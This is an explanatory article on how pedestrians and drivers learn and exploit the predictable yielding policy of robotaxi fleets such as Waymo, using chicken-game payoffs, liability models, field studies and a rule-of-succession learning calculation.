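# How people adapt to a fleet of AI agents that all follow the same known policy

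## What a shared policy is and how people come to adapt to it

Robotaxis are taxis with no human driver. The companies that run them install much the same driving software in hundreds or thousands of cars, so a person who learns how one car behaves in a situation can largely predict how the others will behave. People act on this knowledge. Riley Rojas, who drives in Austin, Texas, posted a video about meeting cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, at stop signs. At a four-way stop, an American junction with a stop sign on every approach, the driver who arrives first should leave first. Rojas goes ahead of the Waymo even when it arrived before her. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes her reason: "I know that automatic car is gonna stop."

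Her rule applies to a whole kind of car, so she can use it with one she has never met before. Such a rule wouldn't make sense for, say, all grey Toyotas, because each has a different driver. People can adapt in the same way wherever many copies of one program deal with the public, and they have also adapted to shared language models, but most of the evidence comes from driving.

### Policy, fleet and contested encounter

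A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses what to do in each situation. Engineers can write one by hand or have a neural network learn it. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest way of learning one, behaviour cloning. Engineers collect many recorded pairs of a situation (sensor readings, the car's speed) and the action an expert driver took in it (steering, throttle, brake). Training then adjusts the network to minimise the average difference between its actions and the expert's across all the pairs. In symbols, the policy is a function π that takes a situation s and returns an action π(s). It may be partly random, so that the same s sometimes leads to different actions. Either way, the policy stays the same until someone changes it, which is why an outsider can learn it.

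A fleet is a set of deployed agents that run the same policy. Its members can behave differently at any given moment because each responds to its own surroundings. Real fleets are also a little less uniform than this definition implies. In July 2026 Waymo was still fitting its sixth-generation driving system to a new Hyundai model, with a specialist on board. Remote staff also step in occasionally. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in the company's filings with the state regulator that the remote team helped cars at 161,824 stops in the third quarter, or 4.9 per thousand miles. Someone who watches a Waymo from the pavement is therefore mostly observing the policy, but also a little human judgement.

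The fleet share, α, is the fraction of all traffic, or of all agents a person meets, that belongs to the fleet. Researchers use the term mixed autonomy for human drivers and automated vehicles sharing the road, as they do today in every city that has robotaxis. People in these cities respond to the robotaxis with habits they formed among human drivers.

Contested encounters matter most for adaptation. In these, two parties want the same stretch of road and one must give way. Examples include the four-way stop, a merge, a pedestrian at the kerb, and two cars facing each other where parked vehicles leave a single lane. Each party can wait or push, which means going first regardless. A fleet vehicle holds its ground if it does not give way when someone pushes. Bullying means forcing a vehicle to give way when it has the right of way, and by that definition Rojas bullies Waymos.

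### What changes when every car is a copy

Drivers adapt to one another. A newcomer to a city soon learns whether local drivers tend to let people merge. But this tendency is an average over thousands of strangers, and the next driver may behave very differently.

People can learn how a fleet behaves from a few encounters. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) describes how Robert Foster, a cyclist in Austin, was behind a car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, when it drifted into the bike lane. He stayed at the junction to see whether it would happen again. Within minutes, two more Cruise cars, one after the other, turned left into the same bike lane. Someone who knows that all three cars run the same software can take this as fair evidence of a rule, at least for that junction and manoeuvre, whereas three human drivers would be far too small a sample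 to show how people drive in Austin.

Such knowledge can also go out of date everywhere at once. Human driving habits shift slowly, one driver at a time, while an operator can in principle put new software into every car overnight. Waymos in San Francisco were once known for letting everybody in. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported that by late 2025 they were bending traffic laws and driving less patiently around pedestrians. At one multilane four-way stop, a Waymo pulled away together with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. Drivers who count on the old courtesy get no warning of such a shift, whether it comes in one release or builds up over several.

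Operators can change where a fleet drives just as abruptly. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several entered an active construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

A human driver who gets cut off may honk, close the gap out of spite, or recognise the offender's car a week later, but a robotaxi does none of this unless its makers program it to. Often there is no passenger to get annoyed either. Hubbard estimates that 47.9 per cent of Waymo's Californian miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. Fear of an angry reaction presumably keeps some drivers polite, and they have little reason to fear one from an empty car.

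Knowledge is also unequal, because people face the same policy each time while an automated vehicle faces a different person. Rahmani and colleagues point out that the vehicle has no access to other road users' intentions and must infer them from movement, context and traffic rules.

### The cycle of adaptation

People adapt to a fleet in a cycle. They first have to recognise the fleet's cars, which is easy when the fleet is marked, meaning that people can tell its cars from human-driven ones. They learn its policy by meeting the cars or watching others meet them, and change their own behaviour to suit it. Then they copy one another. Video makes this much faster, because a viewer of Rojas's clip can adopt her rule without having met a Waymo. Eventually the operator updates the policy, perhaps because its cars are losing time at junctions, so part of what people learned is now wrong and they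 start learning again.

It is hard for an outsider to tell which stage of the cycle they are seeing. Some Austin residents quoted by InsideEVs already thought that the local Waymos had become more aggressive, and a few attributed this to the cars having learned from Austin's drivers. That explanation is a guess, because an operator might make its cars drive more briskly to shorten rides, whether or not anyone has been bullying them.

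People may also respond to what they have learned in ways other than exploiting it. A pedestrian who has seen the cars stop at crosswalk after crosswalk may step out with more trust than before, sometimes too much. A driver stuck behind a car that keeps to the speed limit may start to drive more calmly. Others become warier. The City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* encourages such caution, asking drivers to leave the vehicle some space and not to cut it off or tailgate, because it may stop if its sensors detect something odd. The advice is not evidence of how many drivers follow it, but it is based on the same fact as Rojas's habit, that the car is likely to stop.

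### The scale of robotaxi service

In November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua, all on surface streets after the freeway pause. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 10,000 a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service was open to the public in 14 American cities by September. Waymo plans to add London, Munich and Singapore. California accounts for most of the rides, and Hubbard calculates that it had about 357,000 a week in September, the busiest month so far.

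The other large operator is Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese company Baidu. It is present in 30 cities, and its cars had driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres (about 240 million miles) by the end of October 2026. According to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), the 30 cities are at very different stages, with some still only testing. In Wuhan, long its showcase, Apollo Go suspended commercial service after many of its cars stopped abnormally in late March. Baidu also doubled its fleet in Dubai and is testing on open roads in London, according to its third-quarter results, as summarised in 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). Amazon's Zoox has a smaller service in Las Vegas.

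How often a resident meets a robotaxi depends more on how many cars are in the area than on how many rides they provide. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleets and service areas, which work out to nearly three cars per square kilometre in Los Angeles, about 1.4 in San Francisco and roughly 0.5 in Phoenix. The table shows the estimated fleets alongside the mileage and injury-crash rates that Waymo publishes.

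| Area | Waymo cars, estimate | Driverless miles through June 2026 | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| Austin | over 300 | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |
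| All five | | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo calculates that its cars have had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death. The human figures come from police reports on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. The company weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. It concedes that no comparison is perfect. An independent study over about 50 million miles, covered by TechSpot in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often, but by a smaller margin, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

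Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its totals include any that people caused by pushing in front of its cars. The gap between Waymo's record and the benchmark is widest at intersections, where contested encounters are common. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. For rear-end collisions, the figures are 88 and 169. People's behavior toward Waymos at intersections has therefore rarely led to injury, but crash counts don't show how often people push in without causing a crash.

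Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a further difficulty with Sataua. The software keeps changing, so the car on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. The record averages over a series of policies and over years when the people around the cars were still learning about them.

### The game of chicken

Game theorists model a contested encounter as the game of chicken, which biologists call hawk-dove. Chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Let V be the value of going first and C the loss from a clash when both parties push, such as a dent, an injury or an emergency stop. The table gives your payoff.

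| | The other party pushes | The other party waits |
|---|---|---|
| **You push** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **You wait** | 0 | V/2 |

Someone who pushes against someone who waits gets V, and the one who waits gets 0, losing only the turn. The other two payoffs assume the parties are evenly matched. If both push, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C, for an average of (V − C)/2. If both wait, they somehow settle who goes first, and each does so half the time, for an average of V/2. A clash normally does more harm than a turn is worth, so C is larger than V. With V = 2 and C = 10, for example, two pushers get −4 each, a pusher who meets a waiter gets 2, the waiter gets 0, and two waiters get 1 each. At real junctions, people have a few seconds to creep forward and change their minds, which the model simplifies to a single choice.

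A best response is the choice that gives you the highest payoff, given what the other party will do. In Chicken, your best response is to push if the other party waits, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and to wait if they push, for 0 instead of −4. In an equilibrium, both parties are making a best response to each other, so neither would gain by changing course alone. Chicken has two obvious equilibria, in which one party pushes and the other waits, and a third in which both push some of the time, at random. The payoffs don't favor either of the first two, but traffic law can. The rule at a four-way stop selects the equilibrium in which the first to arrive goes and the later one waits.

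Rojas and the Waymo have ended up in the other one. She arrives second and pushes, and the car waits. As long as it waits, she would do worse by going back to the legal order. Pushing is her better choice even when she isn't certain the car will wait, provided it is likely enough to. But if the next update makes the car hold its ground, pushing will get her −4, the top left corner of the table, instead of 2.

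## Why a car that always yields invites people to push ahead

The payoffs of chicken show how likely the Waymo must be to wait before pushing is Rojas's better choice. Call h the probability that the other party holds its ground. Pushing then pays (V − C)/2 with probability h and V with probability 1 − h. Waiting pays nothing with probability h and V/2 with probability 1 − h. The difference is

push − wait = h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V/2 = (V − hC)/2.

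Pushing is therefore the better choice whenever h is below V/C. In the earlier example, V = 2 and C = 10, so Rojas should go first unless she thinks the chance that the car will pull out anyway is above 20 per cent. V and C cover only her own gains and losses, so damage to the Waymo affects her choice only through h. A company that strongly wants to avoid crashes will build a car that seldom holds its ground, which makes h low.

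### The pedestrian at the kerb

For a pedestrian, a clash is far worse than a lost turn. Suppose V = 1 and C = 50, so the threshold is 2 per cent. If human drivers hold their ground 5 per cent of the time, because they are distracted or stubborn, pushing ahead is worse than waiting by 0.75 and the pedestrian stays on the kerb. If a fleet holds its ground 0.1 per cent of the time, pushing ahead is better by 0.475. The human drivers in this example would stop 95 times out of 100, but the risk of meeting one who won't keeps pedestrians off the road, which benefits all the courteous drivers.

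The formula assumes the two sides in a clash are evenly matched, which a pedestrian and a two-tonne car are not. If the pedestrian loses C in every clash, the threshold drops to about 1 per cent, and human drivers and the fleet are still on opposite sides of it.

All this assumes that the pedestrian knows which kind of car is coming. If people cannot tell the cars apart, they face an average of the two probabilities, weighted by the fleet share α, and pushing pays only when

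0.001α + 0.05(1 − α) < 0.02,

which means α above about 61 per cent. No city is near that. An unmarked fleet would thus be sheltered for a long time by the bad reputation of human drivers, while a marked one can be pushed around from its first day.

The values of V, C and h are invented, but a separately built game gives a similar threshold. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled a cyclist at a zebra crossing who can yield, dismount and walk, or ride across. They assigned a payoff of −500 to being hit while riding and 20 to riding across in front of a car that stops. With these payoffs, the cyclist is indifferent between riding and yielding when a human driver fails to stop about 2.7 per cent of the time. In the equilibrium they simulated, the cyclist always rides in front of an automated car but does so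 only about 6 per cent of the time in front of a human driver. Collisions still become rarer as the share of automated cars rises, because automated cars stop for the cyclist.

### Millard-Ball's crosswalk chicken

The best-known version of this argument is Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He starts with the observation that American pedestrians often have the right of way at crosswalks without a signal but wait anyway, because they weigh a quicker crossing against the risk of injury. Drivers rarely want to hit anyone, but UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* lists his exceptions as distracted drivers, drunk drivers and the occasional sociopath. Where pedestrians always wait, drivers don't expect anyone to step out, which makes stepping out more dangerous and gives pedestrians more reason to wait, according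 to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*.

An automated car yields more reliably than a human driver because it does not drink or look at a phone, and it follows the law. Millard-Ball told Maclean's in *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* that its makers also have a strong reason to keep it cautious, because they would face enormous liability if it saw a pedestrian and hit them anyway. He said such cars are "fundamentally unable to win the game of chicken".

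His conclusion depends on conditions he states himself. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary for planners, he says that pedestrians can cross with impunity provided speeds and sight lines leave the car room to brake. According to TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study*, he also concedes that people must either recognise the automated cars or meet few human drivers. The 61 per cent in the example above quantifies "few".

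A car that always yields gives its passengers a slow ride, which Millard-Ball compares to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Pedestrians would cross wherever they liked, and cyclists would ride in the middle of the lane instead of the gutter. This would not happen on motorways, where neither is allowed. Automated cars might also exploit one another by cutting in, because the other car will predictably brake. *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* (Yvkoff, 2016) quotes Millard-Ball's suggestion that a Honda might be programmed to cut off a Toyota but not another Honda.

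Millard-Ball sketches three futures for cities. In one, which he calls pedestrian supremacy, people on foot take over the dense centres and cars drop their passengers at the edge. In another, governments protect traffic speeds with fences along the pavement, fewer crosswalks and tougher enforcement against jaywalking, and perhaps make pedestrians who break the rules liable for collisions. In the third, travellers go back to driving themselves, because pedestrians can't count on a human driver to yield and so human drivers get through town faster. He doesn't expect any of the three to prevail entirely. There is little evidence so far of a return to human driving, since robotaxi ridership has grown fast, but robotaxis are still far too small a share of traffic to test how slow a city full of them would be.

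### A gain for walkers or a nuisance for passengers

Millard-Ball mostly welcomes the prospect. "In most urban areas, pedestrians have many more rights than they actually assert," he told CityLab for *How Driverless Cars Could Empower Pedestrians* (2016). Pedestrians who step onto a crosswalk in front of a robotaxi are using one of those rights, so they aren't bullying the car in the sense used here, but those who step out mid-block, where the car has priority, are bullying it.

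There is also a historical argument for his view. Maclean's recounts that before cars, vendors traded and children played in the streets. In 1925, cars and trucks killed 7,000 children in the United States, and cities responded largely by moving children to playgrounds and teaching everyone to look both ways. If cars reliably stopped, there would be less reason for these precautions. Millard-Ball suggests that planners could build more streets like the Dutch *woonerf*, where pedestrians share the whole roadway with slow traffic.

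In *Driverless cars on collision course*, Arnold (2018), a transport researcher in Sydney, writes that public space can either be given back to walking and cycling or be fenced off to protect streams of automated vehicles. He compares the fences to the jaywalking laws of a century ago.

Those who see pushing ahead as a nuisance tend to take the passenger's point of view. In a 2021 editorial, Hansen expects robotaxis to do well in suburbs and in towns with few pedestrians, but to lose the right of way to pedestrians in places like Manhattan. If that is correct, the service will be worst where there are the most potential customers.

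The game of chicken supports neither view. The two payoffs add up to V whoever goes first, so pushing ahead only shifts the turn from one party to the other. Whether the city gains depends on factors the payoff table leaves out, such as how many people are in the car, how many are waiting behind it, and how much harm a sudden stop does. A pedestrian who delays an empty robotaxi mainly costs its owner money, unless someone further on is waiting for it.

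### What still keeps people on the kerb

The argument requires a very small h, but no car can stop instantly. Michieli and Badia illustrate this with a second game, in which a pedestrian needs about 2.7 seconds to cross one lane and the approaching car brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. At 30 km/h, their formulas imply that the pedestrian can cross without the car braking if the car is more than about 22 metres away. Between 22 and 13 metres, the pedestrian can force the car to brake. Inside 13 metres, the car cannot slow down enough, whatever its policy, so h is effectively 1 and the pedestrian cannot exploit the car's policy. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs almost 21 metres, so the zone in which a pedestrian can safely force the driver to brake is under two metres long, compared with about nine for the automated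 car. The automated car is easier to exploit partly because it reacts faster.

A car that always yields can still hit someone who steps out too close to it, as a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV to cross mid-block in a school zone. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported that she had minor injuries. Waymo said, in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. On that account, the sensors worked but the car had too little road left to stop. An adult who steps out from behind a parked van because they believe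 Waymos always stop would face the same danger, though the child wasn't trying to exploit anything.

Failures of sensing and judgement also raise h. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) relays a journalist's account of Waymos that drove past him at a marked crosswalk. It makes no difference to the pedestrian whether a car fails to yield by design or by mistake. In the example, people would become as cautious as before if cars failed to yield in more than one encounter in fifty.

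However, people act on the value of h they believe in, and many believe it is high. Yvkoff doubts that most people would bet their lives on the engineers who wrote the software. In a survey of 153 people, *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) found that under 1 per cent would cross at once in front of a fully driverless car, while 41 per cent would wait until it had stopped. The share who would cross at once rose to 8.5 per cent when the car had a display to communicate with pedestrians. Other results are mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian questionnaire in which 493 people were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers, and a virtual-reality experiment in France in which 60 participants hesitated longer in front of the automated ones. These results come mostly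 from people with little or no experience of a real fleet, so they describe initial responses and can't show how those will change with experience.

C also needs a closer look, because a clash need not involve contact. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 people each cross 20 times in front of a small automated car that sometimes slowed down for them. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take tiny steps. Participants went first in 57 per cent of the contested moments. The value of C that best explained when they gave way, measured in lost time, was three seconds. The researchers would have expected something like millions of seconds for a real collision. The figure is surely low partly because nobody could get badly hurt at that speed. Soni and Fox also suggest that people were avoiding the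 discomfort of a machine coming too close. If so, a car could discourage pushing with frequent close approaches that do little harm, because the condition depends on the product hC and not on h alone. A feint would work less well. Hansen dismisses a developer's idea of having the car lurch "safely" at offenders, arguing that pedestrians would soon learn the threat was idle.

Fines work differently, because the pedestrian may have to pay even when the car stops. If F is the expected penalty (its size times the chance of getting caught), the advantage of pushing becomes (V − hC)/2 − F and the threshold falls to (V − 2F)/C. With V = 1, an expected penalty of 0.5 is enough to deter people from pushing in front of a car that always yields. F also includes disapproving looks from bystanders.

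Michieli and Badia use the example of a cyclist to argue that a fine would restore order, and in their revised game the only equilibrium has the cyclist yielding and the car going. They assume the fine is certain, and it reduces the payoff for riding across from 20 to 5. Yielding to a car that also stops was worth 3 in the original game, so the fine alone would not have changed the cyclist's mind. The result depends on also raising that payoff to 15, on the assumption that people value obeying the new rules for its own sake. Real enforcement against jaywalkers is occasional, which makes the expected fine even smaller, and pedestrians can't be fined for crossing at a crosswalk where they have priority.

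Finally, many people dislike taking advantage of others. This lowers the value of a turn won at someone else's expense, and if the discomfort exceeds V/2, they will wait even when h is zero. Experiments can measure how much guilt people feel towards a machine. Millard-Ball told The Register that some people will let the cars through (*Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians*, 2016). In a crowded street, that may not help the car much. If one pedestrian in ten is willing to push ahead, and twenty reach the kerb as the car approaches, the chance that at least one of them steps out is 88 per cent.

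The condition also treats h as fixed, while in a whole population drivers, pedestrians and operators all adjust to one another.

### Taking less care around careful cars

People can rely on a car's caution even when they aren't competing with it for the right of way. A driver who expects the car ahead to avoid any crash may follow more closely or check the mirror less. Economists use the term moral hazard when people take less care because someone else will prevent or pay for the consequences. Moral hazard appeared even in Soni and Fox's experiment, where a safety passenger had to cut the car's power three times. The participants involved said they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard.

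Di, Chen and Talley (2019) modeled this tendency as a game in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*. A lawmaker first decides how to divide the loss from a crash. A single manufacturer then chooses one level of care for all its cars, which represents the quality of their sensors. Finally, human drivers choose how much care to take, balancing the effort against their share of the expected loss. They know whether they are facing an automated car or another human and can adjust their care accordingly.

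If c_A is the car's care and c_H the driver's, the probability of a crash when they meet is

P = 1/(10c_A + 10c_H + 1).

The more careful the car already is, the less a driver's own care reduces the probability of a crash, so the driver has less reason to take care. The liability rule has the opposite effect. When the law sets the same standard for both, the driver's share of the loss is c_A/(c_A + c_H), where c_A is the car's level of care and c_H the driver's, so the share grows as the car becomes more careful. In the base case the first effect is stronger. Drivers take less care around automated cars than around one another, and still less as the fleet grows, until it reaches about 70 per cent of traffic. Beyond that, the manufacturer begins to spend less on sensors and drivers become slightly more attentive again.

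Roads still get safer in the base case, because the crash probability P depends on the sum of the two levels of care, and moral hazard offsets only part of the car's added care. In an example with invented numbers, if the car's care rises from 1 to 1.5 while the driver's falls from 0.5 to 0.3, P drops from 1 in 16 to 1 in 19. If the manufacturer cares mainly about the price of sensors, its cars are less careful than human drivers. People then become more careful around them, but the total crash rate still rises at first as the fleet grows.

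These results come from chosen cost curves, so they aren't estimates of how far real drivers relax. The model also includes the assumption that carelessness around automated cars never spreads to encounters between humans. This matters a great deal because a driver who gets used to following robotaxis too closely may do the same behind a person who brakes late, and the model leaves out any resulting crashes.

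Liability affects the same term as the pedestrian's C, since it determines how much of the cost of a clash the person who caused it must pay. When Di and colleagues set the standard of care for humans at a fifth of the standard for automated cars, drivers took little care, whatever the share of automated cars in traffic. When they set it five times higher, drivers took much more. But as that share grew, the rule that minimised total social cost required less of humans, and once automated cars made up more than half of traffic, the stricter standard applied to the cars. Social cost in the model includes the effort of being careful as well as the crashes, and the manufacturer can provide care at a lower cost than people can.

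## How people recognise the fleet and learn what it will do

In Di and colleagues' liability model, drivers always know whether the car they are facing is automated, but on a real street people have to notice this. Someone who mistakes a fleet car for a human-driven one can't use what they know about the fleet or learn more about it from the encounter.

### Following a car that looks automated

In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether drivers respond to how an automated car drives or to how it looks. Ten drivers each made 14 runs behind an automated or a human-driven car, at steady speeds between 10 and 60 km/h and at changing speeds. In one setting the two lead cars looked alike, and in the other the drivers could tell which was which. The researchers compared the gaps drivers left to the car ahead, in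 distance and in time, and how much their speed varied.

When the cars looked alike, people showed no significant difference in how they followed them. Once the drivers could tell the cars apart, they fell into three groups. Believers kept a shorter headway (the time gap to the car in front) behind the automated car, sceptics kept a longer one, and the rest drove as before, as Soni, Reddy and colleagues summarise in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022). With only ten drivers, the study can't show how common each attitude is and could have missed a small effect of driving style. An average across drivers can still hide differences between the groups, because the believers' shorter headways and the sceptics' longer ones can cancel out.

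That may have happened in Soni and colleagues' own field test on a straight road in the Netherlands. Eighteen men drove their own cars around a Toyota Prius, which the same professional driver drove at the same speeds throughout. On some runs the team added a fake lidar (laser) sensor and a "self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel. Half the participants followed the "automated" car more closely than the ordinary one and half stayed further back, so the average gap hardly changed. The result was clearer at a junction, where participants lowered a hand at the last moment they would still have pulled out in front of the Prius. They lowered it significantly later when the car looked automated.

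Soni and colleagues attribute the contrast to who has to keep the manoeuvre safe. A driver who follows another car controls the distance, but one who pulls out in front relies on the car behind to brake. One would expect people to exploit a cautious car when pulling out, because that is the contested encounter.

People may also judge the traffic as a whole without checking each car. In TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), a British simulator study, 60 drivers had to cross a stream of 20 cars with steadily growing gaps. They accepted smaller gaps when 80 per cent of the cars were automated than when 20 per cent were. The gaps they accepted did not differ significantly by whether the car they pulled out in front of was automated, even though each automated car had a visible sensor on its roof. These drivers seem to have used something like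 the weighted average from the pedestrian example, as if the fleet were unmarked.

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, note that such experiments are small and artificial. They point to an analysis of recordings from ordinary traffic, in which people kept shorter and steadier headways behind automated cars than behind human drivers. This suggests that drivers who trust automated cars outweigh those who are sceptical of them, at least in car-following.

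### For and against marking

Volvo planned in 2016 to leave the automated cars in its pilot programme unmarked, and Yvkoff expected people to think twice before cutting off a car that might have a human at the wheel. Some operators do mark their cars. *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a Chinese junction where every automated car had a rooftop light to show that it was driving itself.

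In late 2021, a survey led by University College London asked 4,860 members of the British public about self-driving vehicles. Space Daily's *UK public want self-driving cars to be labelled* (2022) reports that 86 per cent said the vehicles should be clearly distinguishable, while only 4 per cent disagreed. *Debate worth having*, a blog post by the mapping company HERE, reports that experts were more divided, with nearly half in favour and almost a third against.

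Supporters of labelling automated cars argue that the cars may behave in unfamiliar ways, so other drivers should have the chance to leave them more room. They also see labelling as a matter of consent, since a public road test makes everyone nearby a participant. Opponents worry that a label could shift responsibility for a crash from the manufacturer to other road users, on the grounds that they had been warned. They add that drivers who recognise a test car may treat it differently, which would distort the data it collects. If a fleet usually yields, people can also use the labels to pick out which cars they can push in front of.

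Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026), in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, looked for such effects on Maryland motorways. In 2019 they drove the same Cadillac with and without a roof pod and large "self-driving" signs. An observer in the back seat watched 3,758 passing drivers, while sensors recorded tailgating (less than a second behind for at least 20 seconds) and cut-ins (less than 0.6 seconds ahead). The percentages below come from the study's counts.

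| Conduct of nearby drivers | No signs | Signs | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the car for over two seconds while passing | 2.9% | 29.6% | Yes |
| Moved to a lane further away while passing | 2.5% | 4.8% | Yes |
| Tailgated, among those following | 11.1% | 12.2% | No |
| Cut in closely, among those entering the lane ahead | 11.8% | 13.5% | No |

The signs made people stare and keep away but did not measurably encourage them to push in. Long glances away from the road are associated with a higher crash risk, so the staring is itself a hazard, though it would presumably fade as the cars became familiar. Drivers tailgated less when the roof sign read "Automation ON" than when it read "Automation OFF" (9.8 per cent against 14.1). This suggests they responded to the sign's meaning as well as its novelty, but Jenness and colleagues ran many comparisons, so this difference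 could be due to chance.

Hardly any of these drivers can have encountered an automated car before, so they had no experience to draw on. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people first react to a label than of how they react once they know how the labelled car will behave.

### How many encounters a lesson takes

Let h again be the probability that a fleet car holds its ground. Suppose someone starts with no opinion, so that every value of h between 0 and 1 seems equally likely to them. If the true value is h, the chance of seeing n yields in a row is (1 − h)ⁿ. Weighting each value of h by that chance and taking the average gives

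expected h = ∫ h(1 − h)ⁿ dh ÷ ∫ (1 − h)ⁿ dh = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Statisticians know this result as Laplace's rule of succession. The payoff from pushing depends on h in a straight line, so this average is all the person needs for the decision.

The estimate is 50 per cent before the first encounter, 10 per cent after eight yields and exactly 2 per cent after 48. The pedestrian's threshold in the earlier example was 2 per cent, so the 49th yield brings the estimate below it. A pedestrian who meets the fleet twice a day reaches that point in about 25 days. A driver like Rojas, whose threshold was 20 per cent, needs only four yields, which take two days at the same rate. Other things being equal, drivers should start pushing in front of a new fleet well before pedestrians do.

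If 49 people compare notes, they need only one encounter each and can all learn the policy by the end of the first day. Learning takes longer if there are five equally common brands that people can tell apart. With the same two encounters a day, a person meets each brand once every two and a half days and, working alone, needs about four months to learn each one.

Few people start without an opinion. Someone might expect the fleet to behave like the human drivers in the example, who hold their ground 5 per cent of the time. If they give that expectation as much weight as 20 encounters, they need 31 yields to bring their estimate of how often the fleet refuses below 2 per cent. If they give it as much weight as 200 encounters, they need 301. For the pedestrian with no initial opinion, one refusal doubles the estimate to 2/(n + 2), so they would need 99 encounters in all.

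The calculation treats every yield as equally informative, which overstates how much people learn from some of them. A pedestrian who always waits for the car to stop learns that it stops for people on the kerb, but not what it does when someone steps out. Bolder pedestrians get more evidence about that. Consistent with this, Chang and colleagues found that pedestrians who reported more careless crossing habits, or said they yielded less to vehicles, trusted automated cars more. The researchers suggest that these people gave the cars more occasions to respond safely, while polite pedestrians had few such experiences.

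### Learning from other people

Comparing notes works as well as the formula implies only if people report all their encounters, and they tend to pass on the striking ones. Rojas's video shows a car giving way, but people rarely film uneventful stops. News reports have the opposite bias because they mostly cover crashes. If 49 people each report one encounter and the car refused to give way in one of them, the estimated chance of a refusal is 2/51, or nearly 4 per cent, which is enough to keep the pedestrian in the example on the kerb.

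Interviews in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) suggest that the absence of accident reports in the news gave passengers a baseline of trust, which grew with their own rides and their confidence in government oversight. But trusting the technology doesn't necessarily make people bold in front of it. Participants in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) became more cautious when deciding whether to cross in front of an automated car.

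A short description of an automated car can change how people drive around it. Before the last three "automated" runs, Soni and colleagues gave half their participants a note saying that the car drove very safely and could predict what others would do. The other half read that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings. In the first group, the smallest gap participants would accept fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds on average. Drivers in this group also moved back in 1.3 seconds ahead of the car after overtaking it, compared with 1.7 seconds in runs without a note. Practice may explain part of the change, since the note always came after the earlier runs. But the group that read the unfavourable note had just as much practice, and its gaps hardly changed (6.7 to 6.5 seconds). Some participants said the warning didn't worry them because they could see a person in the driver's seat.

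People can also learn from a third source, watching strangers, but how much they learn depends on what the strangers do. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) placed participants among two kinds of virtual pedestrian. Cautious ones waited until the automated car had stopped, then paused for another second, while daring ones stepped out when it was 25 metres away and hadn't begun to brake. Only the daring ones give an onlooker evidence of how the car responds when someone steps out in front of it while it is moving, and the onlooker gets this evidence without taking any risk.

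### Bolder, calmer or more wary

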